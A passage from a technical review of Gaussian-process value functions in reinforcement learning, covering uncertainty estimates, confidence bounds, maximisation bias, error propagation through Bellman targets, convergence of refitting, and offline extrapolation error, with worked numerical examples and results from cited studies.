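| Method | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
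|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | 1.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| DTC or FITC | 1.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| Subset of regressors | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, Li and Lee (2026) use a GP value function in a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. They fit the kernel on all the data, then switch to DTC for speed, and describe the resulting uncertainty as conditional on the fitted model. DTC restores the variance that the approximation lost, but it cannot correct a length-scale that was already too long.

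Random Fourier features, another common shortcut, approximate the kernel with a fixed number of random waves. The result is a linear model with finitely many weights, and enough data anywhere will determine all of them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows this on data with no inputs between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, the method's uncertainty in this gap was wide. With a million, it was as narrow in the gap as among the data. An inducing-point GP had about the same uncertainty in the gap both times.

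### Learned features that hide new inputs

Distance between raw camera images is a poor measure of how similar two scenes are, so an agent with a camera may use deep kernel learning. A neural network converts each image into a short list of features, and a GP compares the features instead of the images. The variance then depends on how far an image's features are from those in the training data. If the agent has braked only on dry roads and the network gives a snow-covered road the same features as a dry one, the variance for braking on snow will be as small as for braking on a dry road.

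van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. They trained two deep-kernel models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the uncertainty separated new photographs of the same kind from pictures of house numbers. The score was the probability that a house number gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar kind of picture, so 0.5 is chance. One model scored 0.498 with an unconstrained network and 0.959 with a network constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs was high in both cases, at 93.6% and 95.7%, and gave no sign of the difference. The other model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The two versions also used different network architectures, however, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain.

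Ober and colleagues trace the failure to training the network's weights and the kernel together by maximizing the marginal likelihood. They prove that once the signal variance is at its optimum, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ for any model fitted to $n$ points. Only the complexity penalty can then differ between models, and it is smaller when the kernel treats all the inputs as highly correlated. A network has thousands of parameters that can raise these correlations, while a standard kernel has only a few. On 200 points with one input variable, their deep kernel gave correlations close to 1 between all the points, and its predictions swung wildly outside the data.

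In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who developed the method, dispute this explanation. They argue that the optimal signal variance in the formula above depends on the labels and on every other kernel parameter, so a data-fit term remains inside the complexity penalty. They add that if the explanation were complete, it would also apply to the squared-exponential kernel, and fitted length-scales would always be enormous. Their algebra is right, so correlating the inputs more does not raise the marginal likelihood if it worsens the fit to the labels too much. But this does not refute the experimental results, since a flexible enough network may fit the labels and correlate the inputs at the same time. Wilson and colleagues also accept that deep kernels need careful training.

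In one of those experiments, the predictions improved slightly while the uncertainty estimates got worse. Ober and colleagues trained a deep kernel to estimate people's ages from photographs, and increased the number of images in each training step from 100 to 200. The training objective improved from 1.03 to 1.43 per image, and the test error fell slightly. But the log-likelihood of the test labels, which penalises confident mistakes, dropped from −4.7 to −10.4. In the example with 200 points, averaging over many possible networks instead of fitting one solved the problem and made the uncertainty outside the data even larger than with a standard kernel.

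### States with many inputs

A kernel on the raw inputs avoids feature collapse but works poorly when there are many inputs. Suppose a learner scales $d$ independent inputs to a variance of 1. The squared distance between two random state-action pairs is then about $2d$. At a length-scale of 1, the squared-exponential correlation at that distance is 0.14 for two inputs and about two in a billion for 20. With 20 inputs, every new pair is therefore almost uncorrelated with the data, and the variance no longer separates a routine situation from a dangerous one.

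For a Gaussian process to generalise, its length-scale has to grow roughly with $\sqrt d$, which causes the opposite error, predicted uncertainty that is too small. The simulated robot Humanoid, a common test problem, has a state of 348 numbers. With a length-scale of $\sqrt{348}$, random states have a correlation of 0.37. If a state differs from a stored one in a single sensor reading, by five standard deviations, their correlation is still 0.96, and the posterior standard deviation can be as low as 26% of the prior level. A separate length-scale for each input helps only if the data vary enough to show that the sensor matters.

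### Tests on shifted data

Deep Gaussian processes stack layers of GPs, feeding each layer's output into the next. In *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) tested whether these models' uncertainty estimates remain accurate when the inputs change. They compared an ordinary deep GP, a variant called a deep sigma point process and an ensemble of neural networks. One task was to predict a property of protein structures from nine features. The calibration error is the average gap between an interval's confidence level and the share of test values that fall inside it.

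On unaltered test data, this error was 0.026 for the sigma point process, 0.112 for the ensemble and 0.132 for the ordinary deep GP, which was overconfident at nearly every level. The researchers then corrupted the features in five ways, including added noise, rescaling and deletion. Both GP models' errors rose with the severity of the corruption, while the ensemble's stayed near 0.11. According to the paper's abstract, the ensemble was better calibrated under shift, but in the protein results the sigma point process still had the lowest error at most severities. Good calibration on unaltered data was therefore a poor predictor of how quickly each model's calibration would worsen. The corruptions were also random, whereas an agent that maximises its value estimate favours inputs where that estimate is too high.

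Van der Lende and Cardenas-Cartagena (2025), in *Deep Gaussian Process Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply deep GPs to reinforcement learning. They replace the neural networks in PPO, a popular algorithm, with a deep sigma point process that represents both the policy and the value function. They describe its uncertainty estimates as well calibrated but report no measure of calibration and no test of the value uncertainty on out-of-distribution states. They report only returns, running times and the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are.

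They interpret the falling entropy as falling uncertainty. But on Humanoid, the entropy approached zero while the average return at the end of training was 248, against 350 for ordinary PPO. A policy can evidently become almost deterministic without learning to act well.

The closest thing to a shift test is an evaluation under the moon's gravity after training under the earth's. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the GP agent's return fell from 1,611 to 480, while that of ordinary PPO rose from 655 to 914. On Humanoid, the GP agent did better than PPO under lunar gravity, by 626 to 499. These returns do not show whether the value uncertainty rose. It would probably often stay low, because a familiar posture and torque give the GP the same input as before, even though they lead to a different outcome under the new gravity. Since the variance depends on where the data lie, it would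 rise only when the change in gravity led the agent into new states.

### What a confidence bound assumes

Safety-critical applications need a guarantee, not just a typical error. The usual form is a bound

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $f$ is the true function and $\sigma(x)$ the posterior standard deviation. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that it holds with

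$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{\log\det(K + \bar\lambda I) - 2\log\delta}$$

Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. The number $B$ must be an upper limit on the norm of $f$ in the kernel's function space, a kernel-dependent measure of how much $f$ varies.

Of these assumptions, the bound $B$ on this norm is the one a value function is most likely to break. With a squared-exponential kernel of unit variance, a function that rises from 0 to 10 over one length-scale has a norm of at least 12.6. The norm is at least 100 if the same rise happens over a tenth of a length-scale, and at least 1,000 if it happens over a hundredth. A value function that jumps at a wall or at the edge of a platform has no finite norm, so no $B$ is large enough.

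A milder version of the same problem occurs where the best action changes. If two routes lead around an obstacle, the value of a position is the value of the better route, and it has a kink where the two are equal. Functions in the squared-exponential kernel's space are infinitely smooth, so they can't have kinks. When the input is one-dimensional, the Matérn kernels with ν of 3/2 and 5/2 also exclude kinks, while the exponential kernel allows kinks but not jumps. Random transitions can smooth a value function, because the expectation averages over next states, but this effect is small for a precise robot in a fixed maze.

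The theorem also requires the kernel to be chosen in advance, not fitted to the same data. To test the effect of a wrong kernel, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each and fitted GPs with a length-scale of 0.5. Bounds meant to fail at most 1% of the time exceeded that rate for 6 of the 50 functions, and bounds meant to fail at most 0.01% of the time exceeded theirs for 13. When the fitted length-scale was shorter than the true one, the bounds never failed, and the paper proves that they remain valid in this case. Bounds that allow for a wrong kernel also contained every function, but their intervals were about 95 wide on average, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

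Practitioners often skip the theorem and set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests this rule with the correct kernel on 100 functions with a norm of 10. The functions are defined for inputs from −2 to 2, but every data set covers only inputs from 0 to 1. On average, a function left the predicted interval somewhere in its range of inputs for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. Far from the data, the rule allows values between −2 and 2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. Whether a function leaves the interval there depends almost entirely on the function rather than the data set, which probably explains the large spread.

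Choosing $\beta$ properly requires knowing $B$, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about a system. The obvious estimate from data is the norm of the GP's mean, but it tends to be too low. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) therefore proposes a deliberate overestimate that has a statistical guarantee and becomes tighter as samples accumulate.

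Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe instead base safety on known limits on how steeply the function can change and how large the noise can be. A value function with kinks can satisfy the limit on steepness, but one with jumps cannot. Both approaches still treat the difference between a label and the true value as noise. The earlier approach assumes this noise has a mean of zero, and theirs assumes it has a known maximum size. A Bellman target may not meet either condition, because it includes the learner's estimate of the next state's value, which can be wrong in the same direction every time.

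## How selection and bootstrapping spread the error

A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and a Q-learner also uses the highest estimate for the next state when it computes a Bellman target. Both steps favour estimates that are too high. The Bellman target then becomes training data, so an overestimate can raise the predicted values of other state-action pairs.

### Choosing the highest estimate

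Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. With 100 actions, it averages about 2.51. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that, in decisions generally, anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In Q-learning, this effect is called maximisation bias.

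Selection also favours the least reliable estimates. If one of the ten has an error with a standard deviation of 10 and the other nine still have a standard deviation of 1, the unreliable estimate is highest 44% of the time, and its error in those cases averages about 9.

The bias is smaller when the errors are correlated. With a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the highest of the ten estimates averages only 0.49. A GP's errors at neighbouring actions are strongly correlated, so searching a finer grid of actions adds little bias. The bias depends more on how many length-scales the action range covers. In the heteroscedastic GP Q-learning (HGPQ) of Bloor and colleagues, the optimiser starts from 500 candidate actions, but the fitted length-scales cannot fall below a quarter of an action's range, so only a few errors along any one action dimension are close to independent.

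### When the posterior mean is immune

A Bayesian can reply that the optimiser's curse does not apply to a posterior mean. If the prior and the likelihood are right, and the data $D$ alone determine the chosen action $a^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(a^*) \mid D\,\right] = \mu(a^*)$$

The posterior mean is already conditioned on the data that led to the choice, so learning that the chosen action had the highest estimate adds no information.

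Suppose the true values of ten actions come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 9, and the agent measures each action once with noise of variance 16. The highest measurement averages 7.69, but the action behind it is worth only 2.77 on average, and the difference is noise. The posterior mean multiplies every measurement by 9/(9+16) = 0.36, so its prediction for this action also averages 2.77. The agent still picks the action with the highest measurement, but its estimate of that action's value is now correct on average.

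The correction is only as good as the assumptions behind it. The table keeps the true process and changes one assumption at a time.

| What the GP assumes | Average prediction for the chosen action | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prior and noise | 2.77 | 0 |
| Prior variance 36 instead of 9 | 5.33 | 2.56 |
| Noise variance 1 instead of 16 | 6.92 | 4.15 |
| Prior mean 10 instead of 0 | 9.17 | 6.40 |
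| Prior variance 1 instead of 9 | 0.45 | −2.32 |

Selection therefore produces overestimates only if the model is wrong in particular ways. The prior mean may be too high, or the GP may fit its labels too closely because the prior variance is too large or the noise variance too small. A kernel that is too smooth can also overshoot at the edge of the data. The opposite mistakes make the agent too pessimistic.

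Even with a correct prior, the guarantee holds only on average over tasks drawn from that prior, and an agent usually faces one task. If a prior mean of zero is too high for that task, as when every step carries a penalty, the agent has no other tasks in which underestimates could offset its overestimates.

The immunity also covers only the value of the chosen action, while Q-learning's target is the value of the best one. Suppose the next state offers two untried actions with independent values, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The maximum of the posterior means is 0, but the better of the two actions is worth 5.6 on average. Bloor and colleagues derive a bound on this shortfall for continuous actions. If the true Q-function behaves like a draw from the posterior, the maximum of the mean underestimates the optimal value by at most $G^2/4\varrho$ on average over next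 states. Here $G$ limits how steeply the error can change with the action, and $\varrho$ measures how sharply the estimate falls on either side of its peak. Far from the data the mean is flat, so $\varrho$ is close to zero and the bound is too large to be useful.

If the model is correct, the maximum in a Q-learning target is too low on average, so persistent overestimation is a sign that the prior or the likelihood is wrong. In Q-learning the likelihood is almost always wrong, because Bellman targets are biased measurements.

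### How one wrong target produces others

In the earlier example, the agent can take actions 0 to 3 in some state but has tried only action 0, which it found to be worth −10. The GP predicts −0.11 for action 3. Suppose the state is a landing at the top of a staircase, action 3 leads down the stairs and is really worth −50, and action 0 is the best action.

The agent also has a stored transition in which it walked along a corridor, received a reward of 0 and arrived at the landing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct target for the corridor is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The learner instead uses the highest predicted value at the landing, −0.11 for the stairs, and computes a target of −0.1. The error in its estimate for the stairs, which the agent has never taken, makes the target for the familiar corridor 8.9 too high.

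At the next refit, the GP receives −0.1 as the label for the corridor. With a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 1, it predicts −0.1 there with a standard deviation of 1.0. But the label relies on the prediction for the stairs, which had a standard deviation of 10, so the refit makes a guess look like a measurement. The pair that led to the corridor then gets a target that is 8.0 too high. The kernel also raises the predicted values of similar corridors, including any that do not lead to the landing.

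A single overestimate fades as it travels back. If a value is 5 too high, the target one step earlier is 4.5 too high, and the error is 3.0 after five steps and 1.7 after ten. It fades much less if each backup adds a new overestimate. Suppose an action returns the agent to the same state, and at every refit the maximum is 5 above the value the learner has stored for that state. The error $e$ then follows

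$$e \leftarrow 0.9\,(e + 5)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 4.5 after one refit, 8.6 after two and 29 after ten, and it approaches 45 as refitting continues. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would approach 495.

SARSA is less exposed to this because each of its targets uses a next pair that the agent visited, which is normally in the memory too. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a random function from the posterior and maximises it, would add the randomness of the draw to the targets as well. With ten untried actions, each with a standard deviation of 10, the highest sampled value averages 15. Bloor and colleagues use posterior samples to choose actions but compute targets from the posterior mean, which keeps this randomness out of the training data.

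HGPQ also clips each maximum to the range of returns possible from the next time step, to keep overestimated values from spreading to earlier steps. How much this helps depends on the reward bounds. In the pendulum benchmark, no step can earn more than 0, so clipping caps each maximum at 0, only slightly above the best policies' returns. In the chemical reactor benchmark, the upper bound is 1 per step, so the first of the eight steps can use a next value of up to 7, although the whole batch can earn at most about 1.

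An online agent can discover the mistake by going down the stairs, but the correction still has to reach every target that depended on the old estimate. After every episode, HGPQ recomputes all targets from the last time step to the first. An older version of GP Q-learning keeps a table of stored values and moves each one part of the way towards its new target. On the pendulum, the tuned learning rate for this version was 0.0011, so a stored value needs about 630 updates to lose half of an old error.

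### Inferring all the values together

Regression on targets discards the uncertainty in the next value. Gaussian-process temporal differences (GPTD) avoid this by not forming targets. They treat each reward as a noisy measurement of $Q(x) - \gamma Q(x')$, where both values remain unknown.

The two methods differ most clearly on a single transition that earns a reward of 0 and leads to an unvisited pair $x'$. Suppose the values of the starting pair and $x'$ have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 100, the noise variance is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

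Regression on targets replaces $Q(x')$ with its predicted value, 0. The target is 0, so the posterior mean at $x$ is 0 and the variance is 100 × 1/(100+1) = 0.99. The joint model keeps $Q(x')$ unknown. Before the agent sees the reward, its variance is 100 + 0.81 × 100 + 1 = 182, and its covariance with $Q(x)$ is 100. The posterior mean at $x$ is again 0, but the variance is

$$100 - \frac{100^2}{182} \approx 45$$

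The table also shows what happens if the reward is 10.

| Quantity | Regression on targets | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at $x$, reward 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean at $x$, reward 10 | 9.9 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation at $x$ | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Mean at $x'$, reward 10 | 0 | −4.9 |
| Standard deviation at $x'$ | 10.0 | 7.4 |

Under the joint model, the posterior correlation between the two values is 0.99. The agent has learned from the transition almost exactly how the values are related, but little about how high they are. If it later learns that $x'$ is worth 8, its estimate for $x$ immediately rises to about 7.1 and the standard deviation of that estimate falls to 1.0. With regression on targets, the estimate for $x$ stays at 0 until the learner recomputes the target.

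A reward of 10 on the way to $x'$ lowers the model's estimate of $Q(x')$. This odd-looking result follows from a prior that treats $Q(x)$ and $Q(x')$ as independent. A high reward means that $Q(x)$ is high, that $Q(x')$ is low, or both, so the model raises its estimate of the first and lowers its estimate of the second. A kernel that correlates the values of successive pairs would change these adjustments.

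For a whole trajectory, Engel and colleagues write the rewards as $r = HV + N$, where each row of the matrix $H$ contains a 1 for the current state and a $-\gamma$ for the next one. The posterior mean at a state $x$ is

$$\hat V(x) = k(x)^\top H^\top \left(HKH^\top + \Sigma\right)^{-1} r$$

with $k(x)$ the kernel values between $x$ and the visited states. The formula has the same form as ordinary GP regression, except that the data are differences between values.

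Most of the work in the 2005 paper goes into the noise covariance $\Sigma$. Its starting point is that the return the agent collects from a state equals the state's value plus a random residual. The noise in one reward equation is then the residual at the current state minus $\gamma$ times the residual at the next one. Two successive equations share a residual with opposite signs, so their noise is negatively correlated:

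$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 H H^\top$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, this matrix has $1.81\sigma^2$ on the diagonal and $-0.9\sigma^2$ next to it. The original GPTD model used independent noise.

To get this form, Engel and colleagues assume that the residuals at different states are independent, as if each came from a separate run, but on a real trajectory they overlap. Suppose an undiscounted episode lasts 20 steps and the only random reward comes at the end. All 20 returns include that same reward, but the model treats them as 20 independent measurements. If the kernel makes the 20 values nearly equal, the posterior standard deviation is about 22% of what it should be.

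GPTD and its action-value version, GPSARSA, estimate values for the policy the agent is following. Valdettaro and colleagues use the joint model offline, so the next action in each equation comes from the policy under evaluation and may be missing from the data. Their model evaluates a fixed policy because a maximum over actions would make the equation nonlinear, and the posterior would no longer be Gaussian. The learner can still infer the values of one policy, change the policy to raise the posterior mean, and repeat.

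In the example with a reward of 0, the joint model raises the standard deviation but leaves the mean at 0, so an agent that acts only on the mean would choose the same action under either method. The larger standard deviation helps only if the agent uses it, for example in a penalty on uncertain actions or an exploration rule.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

HGPQ returns to regression on targets, which lets it use a maximum, and tries to determine how far to trust each one. Bloor and colleagues split the error of a target at time step $t$ into three parts:

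$$y_i - Q_t^*(x_i) = \underbrace{r_i - \bar r_t(x_i)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{V_{t+1}(s_i') - \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')]}_{\text{next state}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s') - V_{t+1}^*(s')]}_{\text{next estimate}}$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the mean reward, $V_{t+1}$ is the maximum predicted value at the next time step, and a star marks the true optimal value. The expectations are over the next states that can follow $x_i$. The reward part is the random variation in the observed reward, and the next-state part is the random variation in where the transition ended. Both are independent across transitions, so they average out with more data. The next-estimate part is the error in the GP's predictions, and all transitions to the same neighbourhood share it.

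Suppose ten recorded transitions lead to nearly the same state, whose estimated value is 5 too high. In an undiscounted task, all ten targets are 5 too high, and so is their average. With a prior variance of 100 and a noise variance of 1, the GP's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the true value is about 16 standard deviations away.

Adding the next estimate's posterior variance to the noise variance of every target helps, but the formula still treats the targets' errors as independent. If the posterior variance is 25, the standard deviation after ten targets rises to 1.6. After 1,000 targets it is only 0.16, although the error is still 5.

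HGPQ models only the independent part of the error. It leaves the shared part as a bias, which should vanish as the next estimate improves. For each target, it computes the difference between the target and the prediction of a GP fitted to all the others. A shared error cancels, since the neighbouring targets contain it too. A second GP, fitted to the logarithms of the squared differences, estimates how noisy the targets are at each pair. Targets with noisier rewards or next states then have less influence on the value estimate. The posterior variance still omits the shared error, so it can be too small, like the 1.0 in the earlier table.

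Two small artificial tasks show what the noise estimate contributes by comparing HGPQ with a baseline GP that fits one noise level per time step. Each task has one state variable, one action variable and 150 random transitions per time step. In the first, transitions from states below about −0.2 are noisy. In the nearly noise-free region from 0 upwards, HGPQ's average value error was 0.006, against 0.011 for the baseline. In the second, transitions are almost deterministic and the final reward rises steeply at one point. A small mistake about where the rise begins gives the targets on either side errors of opposite sign. The baseline's fitted noise fell to its minimum, and the GP then followed these errors closely. Beyond the rise, HGPQ's error was 0.023, against 0.105 for the baseline. But in the half of the state space that contains the rise, HGPQ was slightly worse, at 0.121 against 0.098.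 The data in both tasks cover the whole space at random, so neither task tests extrapolation to unvisited state-action pairs.

### Results on the five benchmarks

Bloor and colleagues also compared HGPQ with other GP methods, Kalman filters and deep reinforcement learning on five simulated control problems. Two are batch processes, a chemical reactor and a culture of cyanobacteria, in which the agent is rewarded for the amount of product at the end and penalised for violating safety limits. The others are a pendulum that the agent must swing upright, a mass on a spring that it must move to a target, and a linear problem in which the action's effect on the reward changes sign every two steps. Episodes last 8 to 20 steps. Each method had 30 runs per problem.

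The measure of success was how quickly a method closed the gap between the starting return and the best return any method found. The 15 thresholds ranged from half of the gap remaining down to 1%. HGPQ reached 69% of the thresholds within 150 episodes and 77% within 300. Versions of GP Q-learning with a learning rate reached about half within 300 episodes. Of the baselines, some of which had 2,000 episodes, only an ensemble of deep Q-networks eventually did as well as HGPQ.

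HGPQ's advantage varied between problems. It was the fastest method on the pendulum and the spring. On the reactor, it did best among methods given up to 300 episodes, but three others did better with 2,000. On the cyanobacteria problem, GP Q-learning with a constant learning rate kept up with HGPQ for the first 150 episodes. Several simpler methods matched HGPQ on the linear problem.

A separate comparison changed only the variance assigned to each target. The table gives the average final return after 150 episodes, where higher is better. "Minimum noise" is a small constant that represents measurement error, and "next variance" is the posterior variance of the next value.

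| Problem | Minimum noise | Minimum noise + next variance | HGPQ | HGPQ + next variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| Cyanobacteria | −0.356 | −0.049 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| Pendulum | −1.81 | −0.29 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Spring | −0.271 | −0.074 | −0.097 | −0.069 |

The first column is a GP that assumes almost no noise in its targets, and it did worst on all four problems. Adding the next variance recovered most of the lost performance on the pendulum and all of it on the spring, even though the formula wrongly treats a shared error as independent. A rough allowance for uncertainty in the next estimate can evidently help. On the two batch processes, where the noise depends strongly on the state, HGPQ's own estimate mattered more. Adding the next variance to that estimate clearly helped only on the spring, and it slowed early learning on both the spring and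 the pendulum.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled HGPQ's variances among the targets of each time step. This multiplied the final cost by 6.5 on the pendulum and by 3.2 on the spring, so the benefit depends on matching each variance to its target, not just on having a good range of variances.

They also tried to model the shared error by adding its full covariance between targets to a GP with a single noise level. The final return was 105% lower than HGPQ's on the reactor and 74% lower on the cyanobacteria, compared with 25% and 12% lower for the same GP without the covariance. One likely reason is that the shared error, like the value function, is a smooth function of the inputs, so the regression cannot separate the two from the targets alone. A model that allows for a large smooth error can then attribute real differences in value to that error.

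All these results are evidence that noise estimates speed up online learning. They are returns from agents that kept exploring and could correct their mistakes, so they do not show how much the agents overestimated value while learning. An offline learner would face the shared error without new data to correct it.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Bloor and colleagues prove that the value error for HGPQ with a fixed kernel and preassigned variances obeys, with high probability,

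$$e_t(x) \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} e_{t+1}(s',a')\right]$$

The first term is the error of one regression, and the second is the error carried over from the next time step. The backup adds errors from successive steps but does not multiply them. The inequality holds at every state-action pair, but at unvisited pairs $\sigma_t$ is close to its prior level, so the bound is wide. Because of the maximum over $a'$, one poorly known action at the next state is enough to make the bound wide for a familiar pair too.

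The proof that the error vanishes therefore holds only if the explored region includes every action at each of its states and no transition leaves the region. Taking a random action with a fixed probability helps provide this coverage. An offline dataset collected by a competent operator usually lacks it because the operator avoids bad actions.

The proof also requires the expected next value to vary smoothly with the current state-action pair, whatever bounded value function the learner starts from. Random transitions can smooth out jumps in that value function, but deterministic transitions generally carry them into the expected next value at full size.

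Even where the theorem applies, it promises slow progress. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2 and $d$ state and action variables in total, the limit on the error shrinks roughly as

$$n^{-\frac{10-d^2}{2(2+d)(5+d)}}$$

after $n$ episodes. For one state variable and one action variable, halving it takes about 650 times as many episodes. With three variables in total it takes about $10^{24}$ times as many, and with four or more the limit does not shrink at all. If the learner raises the assumed noise on a schedule as data accumulate, the limit shrinks in every dimension, but with the reactor's seven variables, halving it still takes about 19,000 times as many episodes. HGPQ learned the benchmarks within 300 episodes and without such a schedule, so the theorem cannot explain its success there.

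### When repeated refitting diverges

HGPQ makes one backward pass per episode through a fixed number of time steps. In a task without a fixed end, the learner instead refits the same value function repeatedly, and the estimates may never converge.

The Bellman backup alone does not amplify errors. With a discount factor of 0.9, if two value functions differ by at most 10 anywhere, their targets differ by at most 9. Because the backup shrinks the largest difference in this way, it is a contraction, and repeating it converges to the same solution from any starting point. But the learner also fits a regression to the targets, and the regression may enlarge the differences again.

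Averagers, such as nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel averaging, never amplify errors in their labels. Their weights are non-negative and sum to one, so no prediction can change by more than the label that changed most. *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration* explains that averagers interpolate between anchor points instead of extrapolating, and that the Bellman update followed by averaging remains a contraction. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) proves convergence for a wide class of temporal-difference methods with approximators such as k-nearest-neighbour. Linear function approximation, by contrast, can amplify errors and diverge.

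The GP's weights do not have this property. In the earlier overshoot example, the prediction at 1.4 weighted the noise-free labels at 1 and 0 by 1.10 and −0.29. The absolute values of these weights sum to 1.39, which is still above 1 after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.9.

This overshoot alone can make the value estimates diverge. Suppose there is only one action, so no maximum is involved, and every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere. The memory holds one transition from position 0 to position −0.4 and another from position 1 to position 1.4. Let their labels start at −1 and +1. The GP predicts 1.39 at position 1.4, so the new label at position 1 is 0.9 × 1.39 = 1.25. By symmetry, the other label becomes −1.25. Each refit enlarges both labels by about a quarter, and after 20 refits they are −91 and +91.

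Several modifications change the outcome of this example:

- Kernel averaging with the same kernel multiplies the labels by 0.38 at each refit, so they quickly approach zero.
- A learning rate of 0.1 slows the growth to 2.5% per update but does not stop it.
- If rewards can lie between −1 and 1, clipping predicted values to the possible range of −10 to 10 makes the labels settle at −9 and +9, which are stable and wrong.
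- The joint model gives a posterior mean of zero everywhere, because it conditions on both rewards at once and has no labels to recompute.

A larger noise variance also helps, because it makes the GP follow its labels less closely. Here the labels shrink once the assumed noise variance exceeds about a tenth of the signal variance. Chowdhary and colleagues show that similar conditions on the GP's hyperparameters guarantee that GPQ converges in the batch setting, where the stored transitions stay fixed. Liu (2014), in *Efficient Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the condition by plotting the largest error in $Q$ for a noise variance of 0.1, which is too small to meet the condition, and for 1, which is large enough.

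A simple sufficient condition follows from the formula for the weights. For $n$ stored pairs, the absolute weights at any query sum to at most

$$\frac{n\,\sigma_f^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A noise variance $\sigma^2$ of at least $n$ times the signal variance therefore prevents the regression from enlarging any difference between labels. This is far more than most problems need, and it pulls predictions strongly toward the prior mean. With 300 records and a signal variance of 100, the noise variance would have to be 30,000. Even if all 300 records gave the same value for the same pair, the GP would predict only halfway between that value and the prior mean.

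Maximising the marginal likelihood sets the noise variance to match the scatter in the labels, which may be tiny in a nearly deterministic task, but convergence may require a much larger value. When a learner refits its noise variance after every batch, the variance can fall below the level required for convergence even if the environment hasn't changed, as the baseline's did in the task with the steep final reward.

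Other function approximators can have the same problem as GPs. According to *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021), Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that Q-learning's weights can become unstable under function approximation. Liu ran GPQ on this counterexample and on a navigation task called Puddleworld, where two learners with fixed basis functions diverged when the functions were spread evenly over the state space. GPQ chooses the locations of its basis functions from the data, but it still needs enough regularisation.

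A learner can also converge to inaccurate values. Gordon shows that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different one. For an averager, the weights act as probabilities in that other environment. In the example above, kernel averaging at position 1.4 gives a weight of 0.71 to the pair at 1 and 0.29 to the pair at 0. The learner therefore finds the correct values for an environment where an agent arriving at 1.4 is moved at random to 1 or 0 with those probabilities. Similarly, if the nearest record to braking on black ice is braking on a dry road, a nearest-neighbour learner converges to the value of braking on a road that is always dry.

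## What experiments on extrapolation error found

Most experiments on extrapolation error used neural networks, which can learn from a million transitions. These experiments show how badly a value learner can fail when it cannot test its estimates. Part of the failure comes from missing data, which would affect any learner, and the rest depends on how neural networks extrapolate.

### Learning from another agent's data

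In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained pairs of agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first agent controlled the robot and collected data, and the second learned only from that data. Both used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates $Q$ and another learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. They ran three versions of the experiment, each with five random seeds.

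| Regime | Data for the second agent | Result for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million transitions from the first agent's training, with strong noise in its actions for variety | Unstable value estimates and much lower returns than the first agent |
| Concurrent | The first agent's transitions as they arrive, while both agents train on them | Much lower returns in every trial |
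| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent | Soon chose actions the expert would not take; its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn |

The concurrent regime is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. They differed only in their random starting networks and in which one controlled the robot. The first agent controlled it, so the shared data corrected that agent's overestimates, but not the second agent's overestimates of actions that the first never took.

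The expert data explains the imitation result. It contains few mistakes, so the learner has little evidence that other actions are bad.

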